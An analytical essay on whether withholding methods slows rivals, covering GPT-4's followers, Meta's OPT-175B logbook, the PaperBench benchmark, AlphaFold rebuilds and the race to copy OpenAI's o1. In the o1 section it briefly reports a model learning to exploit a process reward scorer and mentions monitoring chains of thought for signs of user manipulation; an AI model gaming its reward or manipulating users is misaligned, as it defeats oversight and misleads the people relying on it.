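Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, just under a year after GPT-4, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, 16 months after GPT-4, and also published a paper about its training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured scores of 48% for Claude 3 Opus and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

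Rivals did not have to wait for OpenAI to publish its methods to catch up with GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus had already overtaken the model by May 2024, when Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an assessment of the company's transparency about GPT-4, still recorded no new disclosure about how OpenAI had built the dataset.

OpenAI's best model also improved during the year that rivals took to pass the original GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored 43% on the same science questions.

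### Did withholding the method make a difference?

Rivals took about 12 months to match GPT-3, whose method was published, and about 12 months to match GPT-4, whose method was withheld. These equal times show that secrecy caused no delay only if the two models were equally hard to match and rivals were equally able and eager to match them.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | October 2019 (Cottier's guess) | August 2022 |
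| Paper or release | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Training method | Mostly published | Mostly withheld |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Comparable model from another company | HyperCLOVA, 12 months | Claude 3 Opus, 12 months |
| Comparable model with weights available outside its developer | OPT-175B, about 2 years (researchers only) | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months |

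GPT-4 was much more expensive to match than GPT-3. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training it took nearly 70 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of about 26 to 140 times. Better chips made up for some of the difference. Nvidia's H100, used for several later models, can do about three times as many operations per second as the A100, which was common among GPT-3's followers. At equal efficiency, a developer using H100s to repeat GPT-4's training would still have needed about 20 times as much chip time as one using A100s to repeat GPT-3's. That would probably have lengthened the wait for a match even if OpenAI had published everything.

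Other changes should have shortened it. In 2020 many developers did not yet believe that making language models larger was the main route to better ones. By the time GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT had been available for three and a half months, Google and Microsoft were rushing to add AI to their products, and investors were funding new competitors. Mistral, a French company only about nine months old, released Mistral Large in February 2024 after reportedly spending less than €20 million on training it. By July 2024, on Epoch AI's estimates, Mistral, Zhipu AI, Nvidia and Meta had each trained a model with at least half as much compute as GPT-4. (The estimate for Zhipu AI could be wrong by a factor of ten.)

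These influences can hide an effect of secrecy completely. The change in the time to parity between the two cases is

change = effect of secrecy + effect of higher cost − effect of more rivals and money

and the left-hand side is about zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the higher cost added four months and the extra rivals and money saved eight. Secrecy must then have added four months. If the rivals and money saved only four, secrecy added nothing. The two dates fit both stories equally well.

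The two 12-month figures measure slightly different things, because HyperCLOVA counts for its compute and Claude 3 Opus for its test scores. The GPT-3 figure would be seven months if counted from the GPT-3 paper to the completion of Gopher, and nineteen if counted to Gopher's publication. The GPT-4 figure also depends on the test used. Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4, scored 35% on the science questions, two points higher than GPT-4. That difference is within the margin of error, and guessing would score 25%, so the test did not distinguish well between models of that generation.

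The contrast between GPT-3's published method and GPT-4's withheld one is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI kept GPT-3's training software to itself, while much of what a developer needed for a model like GPT-4, including DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, was already public when OpenAI launched it. Anthropic was also an unusual follower because its founders came from OpenAI, where some had worked on GPT-3. They had left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, but they did not have to learn from papers how to build large models.

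The timeline still limits how long the secrecy can have delayed rivals after GPT-4's release. Anthropic passed GPT-4 about 12 months after launch. If three of those months are allowed for a training run, as before, publishing the method on launch day could have saved Anthropic at most nine months, and probably less, because a run of that size also takes time to prepare. If OpenAI had published the method as soon as training ended, rivals could have gained up to seven more months, but that part of the delay came from withholding the model as well as the method.

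Mistral Large is weak evidence that the methods GPT-4's rivals lacked did not give it a decisive advantage for long. It appeared just under a year after GPT-4, used about half as much compute on Epoch AI's estimate, and scored 34% on the science questions. The reasoning is the same as for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in that a developer with a serious gap in methods should have needed more compute. The evidence is weak because it comes from one test, on which both models scored close to the level of guessing, and Mistral may have been behind in abilities that the test does not measure.

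Withholding GPT-3's training methods would also have delayed some developers more than others. Cottier's estimate of a six-month delay is plausible, though very uncertain, for DeepMind and Google, which had the chips and the staff. EleutherAI was so short of compute that withholding the paper would hardly have delayed it.

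## Rebuilding GPT-3 from its paper: what publications leave out

In 2021 Meta set out to copy GPT-3. Its engineers had OpenAI's paper, about a thousand chips and three months. Their model, OPT-175B, came close to GPT-3 on standard tests, but only after a month of false starts and a training run that took almost twice as long as planned. Meta also released a 114-page logbook that shows which problems the engineers had to solve without help from the paper.

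### What went wrong in training

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk by Susan Zhang of Meta about the project. Her team of five engineers had calculated that the model needed 33 days of continuous training, which left about two months for preparation. In the first month they made about ten false starts. They began with settings from another project at their own laboratory and later moved towards the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They also found a bug in the code that splits the model's calculations between chips. The bug made some of the early experiments worthless, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which quote from the logbook. The eleventh run was the first attempt at full training, but it soon ran into serious problems, and the engineers replaced it with a twelfth.

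Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and estimates that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. Together, that is about one restart every 14 hours. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. They replaced over 100 machines during the run.

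The model's loss, which should fall during training, also sometimes rose sharply. The engineers could usually recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, but choosing the checkpoint was difficult. OPT-175B stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, which saves memory but rounds very small values to zero. To preserve those values, the training software multiplied the loss by a factor *s* before computing the gradient (the proposed change to the weights), then divided the gradient by *s*. It lowered *s* automatically whenever the results became too large to store. The engineers noticed that the loss tended to rise sharply when *s* fell towards zero and the values in the model's last layer grew rapidly, so they restarted from points where *s* was still at least 1 and after which those values shrank.

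Early in training they had also tightened a safeguard called gradient clipping. If the gradient *g* is longer than a limit *c*, the software shortens it:

g → c × g / ‖g‖

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Lowering *c* from 1.0 to 0.3 meant that a gradient of length 3 shrank to 0.3 instead of 1, so one unusual batch of text could do less damage. The engineers also tried a simpler optimisation method, but switched back when it stopped making progress. Resetting *s* fixed only some of the divergences.

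### What OpenAI's paper could have prevented

The most useful part of the GPT-3 paper was its training settings. A single training run cost too much for the engineers to search systematically for better values, so they eventually followed other teams' published settings as closely as they could. Starting from GPT-3's settings would probably have saved them part of the first month.

In a fuller paper, OpenAI could have warned Meta's team to expect frequent breakdowns and keep spare machines ready. It could also have described any divergences it had met in training and how it dealt with them. But such advice might not have worked on Meta's equipment. Zhang said that the best settings seemed to differ between two generations of Nvidia chips, and that many problems at full size were hard to reproduce in smaller models. Nor could stability be reliably predicted from size, since a 66-billion-parameter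 version proved less stable than the 175-billion one.

Some of the problems were specific to Meta. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection released after the GPT-3 paper, because those parts made training less stable in a small trial. OpenAI could not have warned them about that or about a bug in Meta's own code, though Meta might have avoided the bug if OpenAI had released its training software.

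Even the tests were hard to repeat. On one reading-comprehension test, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's online service. They suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently.

The dates give a rough idea of how much time all this cost. The web page *OPT-175B* puts the training at 4.3 × 10²³ operations. With 992 chips each performing 147 trillion operations a second, that takes

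4.3 × 10²³ / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

Training actually took 63 days, or 56 by Zhang's count, so the team lost three to four weeks. Including the month of false starts, it lost about two months. At the logbook's figure of $2,500 an hour for idle machines, the weeks lost during training alone cost roughly $1.3–1.7 million.

The gaps in the paper probably delayed Meta by less than two months, since hardware fails for everyone and 147 trillion operations a second was the chips' highest speed, not their average. A newcomer would have lost more time, though, because Meta had already trained a conventional language model with 13 billion parameters and a sparse one with 1.1 trillion. This fits Cottier's ranking of engineering expertise as the second-largest obstacle, after compute. OPT-175B appeared two years after GPT-3, so problems during the project account for only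 a small part of that lag.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is sociologists' term for know-how that people do not or cannot write down. The classic study of how it spreads is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which is about the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this laser in early 1970. It was a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which nobody else had managed. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, then visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

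Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one running. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved a longer stay at another laboratory. Every laboratory that passed on information had built a working laser itself. Two interviewees described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

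Often the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossible. But a third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation on this point could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest type of laser could make another in a few days.

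But some of what the articles left out was not tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins's evidence therefore shows that the articles were insufficient, but not how much more they could have included. Collins also chose a new, experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there.

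His study also includes a case of secrecy. The Canadians built a simple version of the laser early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one that autumn, and both stayed classified for two years. A British government laboratory and a French one built the sophisticated type no more than six months after the Canadians, but apparently never thought of the simpler design. Keeping a method secret for two years can therefore delay others by anything from a few months to the full two years, depending on whether they think of it themselves.

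Software should be easier to pass on than a laser, because anyone can copy code exactly. Much of the know-how behind OPT-175B has also since been written down, and know-how that delays followers at first can become course material a few years later. Meta AI explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it released the logbook so that others could build on its work. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the logbook with other public ones and recommends such records as one of the best sources on unstable training. By August 2026, a course for users of large scientific computers was teaching checkpointing and automatic restarts (Foreman, *Pretraining LLMs*, 2026).

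### Can AI agents rebuild a method from a paper?

If AI systems could do the engineering, a follower would need less experience of its own. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tested how well AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. An agent received a paper and had to write all the code for the paper's experiments from scratch. It could search the internet but not use the original code. The researchers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine to see whether it reproduced the results.

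They worked with an author of each paper to break its contributions down into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The requirements form a tree, and each branch receives the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here *s* is each item's score and *w* is its weight. If three requirements have equal weight, an agent that passes the two for code but fails the one for the result gets 67%, even though it has not replicated the finding. A score of 21% therefore does not mean that an agent rebuilt one paper in five.

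| Attempt | Papers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 21.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 20 | 13.2% |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 20 | 24.4% |
| o1, judged only on its code | 20 | 43.4% |
| o1, on the papers given to people | 3 | 26.6% |
| Best of three people, after 48 hours | 3 | 41.4% |

Each agent had one graphics chip and, in the main experiment, at most 12 hours. The people were current or former doctoral students in machine learning. On the papers they attempted, o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people were ahead after a day. The agents could draw up plans with many steps but did not carry them out. (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, a later study that used the code-only version of the test, gave its agents just one hour because more time had brought so little improvement, as its appendix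 explains.)

The human score of 41.4% does not show that most of a paper's method is missing from its text, because people had only 48 hours for work that normally takes experts at least several days. The way the researchers prepared the test is better evidence of gaps. They gave each agent and each person an extra document with clarifications from the paper's authors, and they found that the authors' published code was often incomplete or faulty. Scores would probably have been lower with only the paper to go on.

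An AI model did the grading. When the researchers compared it with human graders, it scored 0.83 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, so small differences between agents' scores mean little.

These scores are also out of date, because the leading models have improved greatly since then. Starace and colleagues thought that even the models they tested could score higher, and o1's score did rise from 13.2% to 24.4% after they changed its prompts and stopped it from quitting early.

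### Know-how and the delay due to secrecy

A developer that publishes its method gives away less than it may fear, because followers still have to learn how to make the method work. This know-how protects even a developer that publishes everything, at least until its staff leave or someone writes the know-how down. Followers' need to learn it can also make withholding the method less effective, as a wait for chips can.

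Let *D* be the time a follower needs to discover a withheld method and *K* the time it needs to acquire the know-how. If it does both at once, it is ready to train after *K* months when the method is public, and after *D* or *K* months, whichever is longer, when the method is secret. Training takes equally long in both cases, so

delay due to secrecy = D − K if D is longer than K, and zero otherwise

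If the follower can't start acquiring the know-how until it discovers the method, the delay is the full *D*. Real cases fall in between. A team can practise running thousands of chips on any large model, but it can learn what destabilises a particular technique only after it knows the technique.

The table shows what AI agents could change when the follower does both at once. The durations are invented, and training takes three months in every row.

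| | Time to match, method published | Time to match, method withheld | Delay due to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents: D = 4, K = 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Agents speed up engineering: D = 4, K = 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Agents also speed up discovery: D = 2, K = 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If AI agents speed up only engineering, a published method spreads two months sooner and secrecy becomes three times as effective, because discovery is then the slow part. If they also speed up discovery, the advantage of secrecy shrinks again. PaperBench measures only engineering ability, since every agent starts with a description of the method.

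It also measures that ability on experiments small enough for one chip. Meta's engineers ran into many of their hardest problems only at full size, where each attempt took a thousand chips. An agent could watch such a run day and night and apply what earlier teams recorded in their logbooks. For problems nobody had recorded, it would have to experiment at full size as the engineers did, so a follower short of compute would still learn slowly.

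## AlphaFold: academics rebuild a withheld method in seven months

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means computing that shape from the amino acid sequence, which can save a laboratory months or years of experiments.

DeepMind largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, but it published only an outline of the method at first and the full method in July 2021. In the meantime, a university group used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate system. In 2024, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's method at once but withheld the code and weights. Both cases involve the same company and field, so they are easier to compare than GPT-3 and GPT-4.

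### What DeepMind showed in 2020

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Teams predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was 2.8 ångströms. The contest ran from May to July 2020, so DeepMind had a working system about half a year before it presented the results on 1 December.

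DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold2 lasted 30 minutes. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist working on the same problem, complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that it "barely resembled a methods talk". Two years earlier, DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold in enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. This time it promised a paper and software but gave no date. According to the Oxford blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here*, the best public account of the design until the paper came out was one diagram in a press release.

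David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had come second in the contest. Minkyung Baek, a member of his team, felt as though she had lost her job, but the talk also gave her ideas she was eager to try. *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Portside's reprint of a *Nature* news report by Ewen Callaway, describes both reactions.

### What the academics knew

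In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021), Baek, DiMaio and colleagues list five features of AlphaFold 2 that they knew from the conference.

Biologists line up a protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. Earlier systems reduced this alignment to statistics about pairs of positions, while AlphaFold 2 took the aligned sequences themselves as input. It also used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate any two positions directly, however far apart they are in the chain. It processed the sequences and the distances between amino acids in two parallel tracks, which repeatedly exchanged information.

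The fourth was a structure module that adjusted the positions of the atoms and was equivariant: if the input is rotated or shifted, the output moves in the same way. For a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, this means

f(Rx + t) = R f(x) + t

so the network does not have to learn every orientation of a protein separately. The fifth was end-to-end training, in which the error in the final structure is used to adjust every weight in the network. Earlier systems usually predicted distances first and left a separate program to turn them into a structure.

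### What they had to find

The outline omitted how the tracks exchanged information, so Baek and colleagues tried many arrangements. They first built a two-track network that clearly outperformed their contest entry. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which DeepMind's design did not have, raised accuracy further. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained the network on pieces totaling 260 amino acids and averaged its predictions for overlapping pieces.

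By 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was making predictions in CAMEO, a continuous blind test. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other server tested there on 69 medium and hard proteins. Epoch AI notes that its training took four weeks. If the version in CAMEO also took four weeks to train, the group had settled on a design by about mid-April.

The group posted its RoseTTAFold preprint on 15 June, and the journal version appeared on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's paper and code. RoseTTAFold did not force DeepMind to publish, since DeepMind had already submitted its paper on 11 May, according to the WIRED article *Without Code for DeepMind's Protein AI, One Lab Wrote Its Own* (2021). AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that DeepMind had been planning to release the code since well before the preprint.

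DeepMind's paper contained a good deal that the talk had left out. One example is based on the triangle inequality. For any three amino acids *i*, *j* and *k*, the distances must satisfy

dᵢⱼ ≤ dᵢₖ + dₖⱼ

AlphaFold 2 updates its information about each pair using the two other pairs in the triangle, which makes consistent distances easier to learn but doesn't directly enforce this rule. The paper also introduced a new measure of error for training, and "recycling", in which the network takes its own prediction as input and improves it. DeepMind also used a trained network to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, then trained a new network on the most confident predictions together with real structures. In his Nobel lecture, project leader John Jumper showed a slide that gave "All of it" as the answer to which parts mattered (Jumper, 2024).

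Others had already found some of these ideas. Baek and colleagues fed RoseTTAFold's predictions back into it, much as AlphaFold does in recycling. This produced some better structures, but the network could not reliably identify them. Researchers at Facebook independently developed another component, training a network to fill in hidden parts of an alignment, and published it before DeepMind did.

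The outline also misled people. DeepMind had called its structure module an "SE(3)-equivariant transformer", and many outsiders, including AlQuraishi, assumed it resembled a published design with the same name. Baek and colleagues used that published design in RoseTTAFold. DeepMind's module turned out to work differently, and removing its central component hardly reduced accuracy as long as recycling stayed on. Followers could learn from the outline what AlphaFold 2 contained, but not which parts were important.

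### How close they came

The usual comparison uses the TM-score, which measures how well a predicted structure matches the real one when the two are laid over each other:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here *L* is the number of amino acids, *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid *i*, and *d₀* is a scale of several ångströms that grows with the protein's length. A perfect prediction scores 1, or 100%. Epoch AI estimates from a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. If the errors were spread evenly along a protein, those scores would mean that RoseTTAFold's errors were about one and a half times as large as AlphaFold 2's. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* therefore somewhat overstates the result in claiming that the group had "largely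 recreated" DeepMind's performance.

Secrecy accounted for only part of this gap. Baek and colleagues suggest that their hardware limited the size of their models, that DeepMind may have had a better architecture or training objective, and that it spent more computing on each prediction. DeepMind's paper weakens the last explanation, because it reports that averaging over repeated runs made predictions eight times slower but added little or no accuracy. Baek also noted that her laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind's software engineering would be the hardest part for academics to copy, and a paper would not have given them that skill.

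Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹, roughly twice as many. This ratio is uncertain because the RoseTTAFold estimate is based on a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, but the chips also have circuits for matrix calculations that are about four times as fast. If the group used those circuits just as efficiently, RoseTTAFold took more compute than AlphaFold 2. But DeepMind trained several versions of its network, so its whole project used more compute than a single run.

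Without DeepMind, the academics would probably have needed much longer. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi guessed that they would have taken at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This is one expert's opinion, and it had changed. Soon after the contest he had said ten years, while a friend said two. Even two years is far longer than the six and a half months between the talk and the RoseTTAFold preprint. Most of the time saved came from knowing that the problem could be solved and roughly how. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker said, as GeekWire reports.

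### AlphaFold 3: the method without the code

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. The model also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper described the method in detail, but outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. On 11 November, DeepMind released the code and offered academics the weights on request.

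Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released a version, Chai-1, on 9 September 2024, four months after the paper. Researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its version, Protenix, in January 2025. Of the three, only Chai-1 came out before DeepMind's code. On PoseBusters, a test of placing small molecules in proteins, Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77%, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The MIT researchers and ByteDance also reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. These are the developers' own results, so they do not prove that the new versions match AlphaFold 3 on every task.

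| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Results presented | 1 December 2020 | 8 May 2024 |
| Full method published | 15 July 2021 | 8 May 2024 |
| Code released | 15 July 2021 | 11 November 2024 |
| Outside version | RoseTTAFold, after 6.5 months | Chai-1, after 4 months |
| Accuracy, outside version against original | About 80% against 90% (TM-score) | 77% against 76% (PoseBusters) |

### How many months did secrecy add?

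How long secrecy delayed other developers depends on the accuracy they needed. Chai Discovery built its system in four months in 2024. If Baker's group could have built RoseTTAFold as quickly with the full paper in December 2020, secrecy delayed a system of that quality by about two and a half months. No outsider is known to have matched AlphaFold 2 itself before DeepMind published, seven and a half months after the talk. On the same assumption, the delay at that level would have been at least three and a half months if DeepMind had never published. The upper limit is unknown because DeepMind did publish.

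Four months is probably too short for 2020, though, because the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could start from AlphaFold 2's design and code, which had been public for almost three years. If Baker's group had needed six months even with the paper, the first delay would shrink to about two weeks and the second to at least six weeks. OpenFold, a complete rebuild of AlphaFold 2 from its paper, took longer still. A group of laboratories and companies released it in 2022, according to Communications of the ACM, but they had less reason to hurry because anyone could already run the original.

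AlphaFold 2 still gave better results on average than RoseTTAFold at the next contest, in late 2022. By then many teams were building on DeepMind's code, so they had little reason to close the gap with their own methods. The later results therefore don't show how long the gap would have lasted if DeepMind hadn't released its code.

### Why language models may be different

AlphaFold 2 was easier to rebuild than a leading language model partly because it took far less compute to train. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 7,000 times as much. Baker's group trained RoseTTAFold on 64 chips, while Meta used 992 to copy GPT-3. Even so, the group's hardware limited the size of the models it could try.

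The data were also public. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free international archive, and from large collections of protein sequences. DeepMind used one specially made collection, which was also public, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Language model developers usually keep their data secret, so a follower that works out the architecture still has to assemble a good training set.

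Baker's group also had a clear target. Each protein has a measured structure to compare with the prediction, and blind tests show whether a change has helped. Progress in language models is harder to measure. DeepMind had also revealed more in its talk than OpenAI did in its report on GPT-4, so the seven months don't show how long followers need when they can study only the finished product.

Developers trying to copy a language model have other advantages over those who rebuilt AlphaFold 2. Outsiders could not run AlphaFold 2 themselves until July 2021, whereas any customer can question a chatbot and train another model on its answers. The largest of these developers also employ many engineers and have far more money than a university laboratory. Epoch AI mentions RoseTTAFold alongside OpenAI's o1, which several companies followed within months with their own reasoning models.

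## OpenAI's o1: how quickly rivals worked out reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, and released an early version called o1-preview, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek put a rival model online ten weeks later, and Google, Moonshot AI and Anthropic had released theirs by the end of February 2025. Before the announcement, OpenAI had also hidden that the method worked, perhaps for ten months. Hiding this seems to have delayed rivals for longer than withholding the method did, though the delay it caused is much harder to measure.

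### What OpenAI had found

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. For two years before o1, people had been prompting ordinary models to do something similar. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, linked o1 to the practice of telling a model to "think step by step", which he traced to a paper from May 2022. But ordinary models learned to write out their reasoning from solutions that people wrote, which usually leave out the wrong turns and the checking.

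OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead. In the general form of this training, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely. It pushes up

expected reward = Σ p(c) × r(c)

where *c* runs over all the chains the model might write, *p(c)* is the probability of writing that chain, and *r(c)* is 1 if the chain ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in the formula depends on how the working looks. If chains that include a second check succeed more often, the model learns to check, even though nobody gave it an example of checking.

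OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o, the company's previous model, scored 9%. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score only to 13%.

### The hidden result

Buck and Anders arrive at ten months by counting from November 2023, when OpenAI already had a project called "Q*", to the release of o1-preview. The project may have begun earlier, and OpenAI may not have had a model worth announcing in 2023.

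Rivals already had many of the ingredients. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview published by the OpenAI investor Sequoia Capital, describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's main reasoning model, lists earlier public research. In 2022, for example, researchers introduced STaR, a method that trains a model on whichever of its own chains of thought led to correct answers. Others had rewarded models for sound intermediate steps or shown that models do better with more compute per answer. In 2024, DeepSeek itself published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.

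However, few of these studies used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and Moonshot AI later wrote that the published attempts had not produced competitive results. A laboratory reading the studies could tell that the idea was promising, but not that it would raise an exam score from 9% to 74%.

Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. This is hearsay, but if it is true, OpenAI's rivals were further behind than OpenAI believed, and its secret was more valuable than it realised.

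### What OpenAI announced and what it kept

The announcement removed most of rivals' doubt about whether to try building reasoning models. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and said this training used data very efficiently. It published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to reason through each problem. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, so a rival could expect more compute to bring further gains.

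OpenAI also described behaviors o1 had learned, such as correcting its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and abandoning an approach that wasn't working. It published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems, which showed rivals what to aim for. It also explained that, for a programming contest, a specially trained version wrote many candidate programs per problem and submitted 50 of them. Choosing those 50 using test cases and a learned scoring function earned 213 points, while a random choice would have earned 156.

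OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it calculated rewards or how much compute it used. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from customers, who saw a model-written summary instead. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding them, including "competitive advantage" and safety. The company wanted to be able to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. To keep it useful for that, OpenAI could not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way.

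DeepSeek's failed experiments give some idea of how much extra work the missing details created for a follower. Guo and colleagues tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the working as well as the final answer. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. But a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and they could not train a good enough evaluator to guide the search. In their early trials on small models, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Reinforcement learning began to work well only on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

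If OpenAI had found the same things, a page of its advice could have spared DeepSeek much of this. Moonshot AI, working separately, also settled on a method without step-by-step rewards or tree search.

### The followers

| Model | Developer | Release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 3 months |
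| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 5 months |

Alibaba also released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in late 2024.

The earliest date needs the most care. In its announcement of R1-Lite-Preview, DeepSeek (2024) claimed to match o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and it included its own chart showing that accuracy rose as the model thought for longer. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's figures, in which the model scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview and was ahead on three of six tests. But users could try it only through a website that allowed 50 messages a day, and Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* points out that DeepSeek had supplied no detailed benchmarks or description of the training. o1-preview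 was also weaker than the full o1, which had already scored 74% on AIME in September, though customers could not yet use it.

R1-Lite-Preview is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek had some version of the method working within ten weeks, but it still trailed OpenAI's best model. R1 and Kimi k1.5 came much closer, scoring 79.8% and 77.5% on AIME.

Anthropic may have been faster than its release date suggests. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds it believable. The claim deserves very little weight, because Epoch AI names no source and "reimplemented" could mean anything from a small model that improved on a few mathematics problems to a full-size system. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic reproduced the method five months before it released a product.

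### How closely R1 matched o1

Most claims that DeepSeek caught up in four months rest on mathematics and programming contests. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 from 17 December 2024:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
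| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may have run the tests differently, so small differences in the table mean little.

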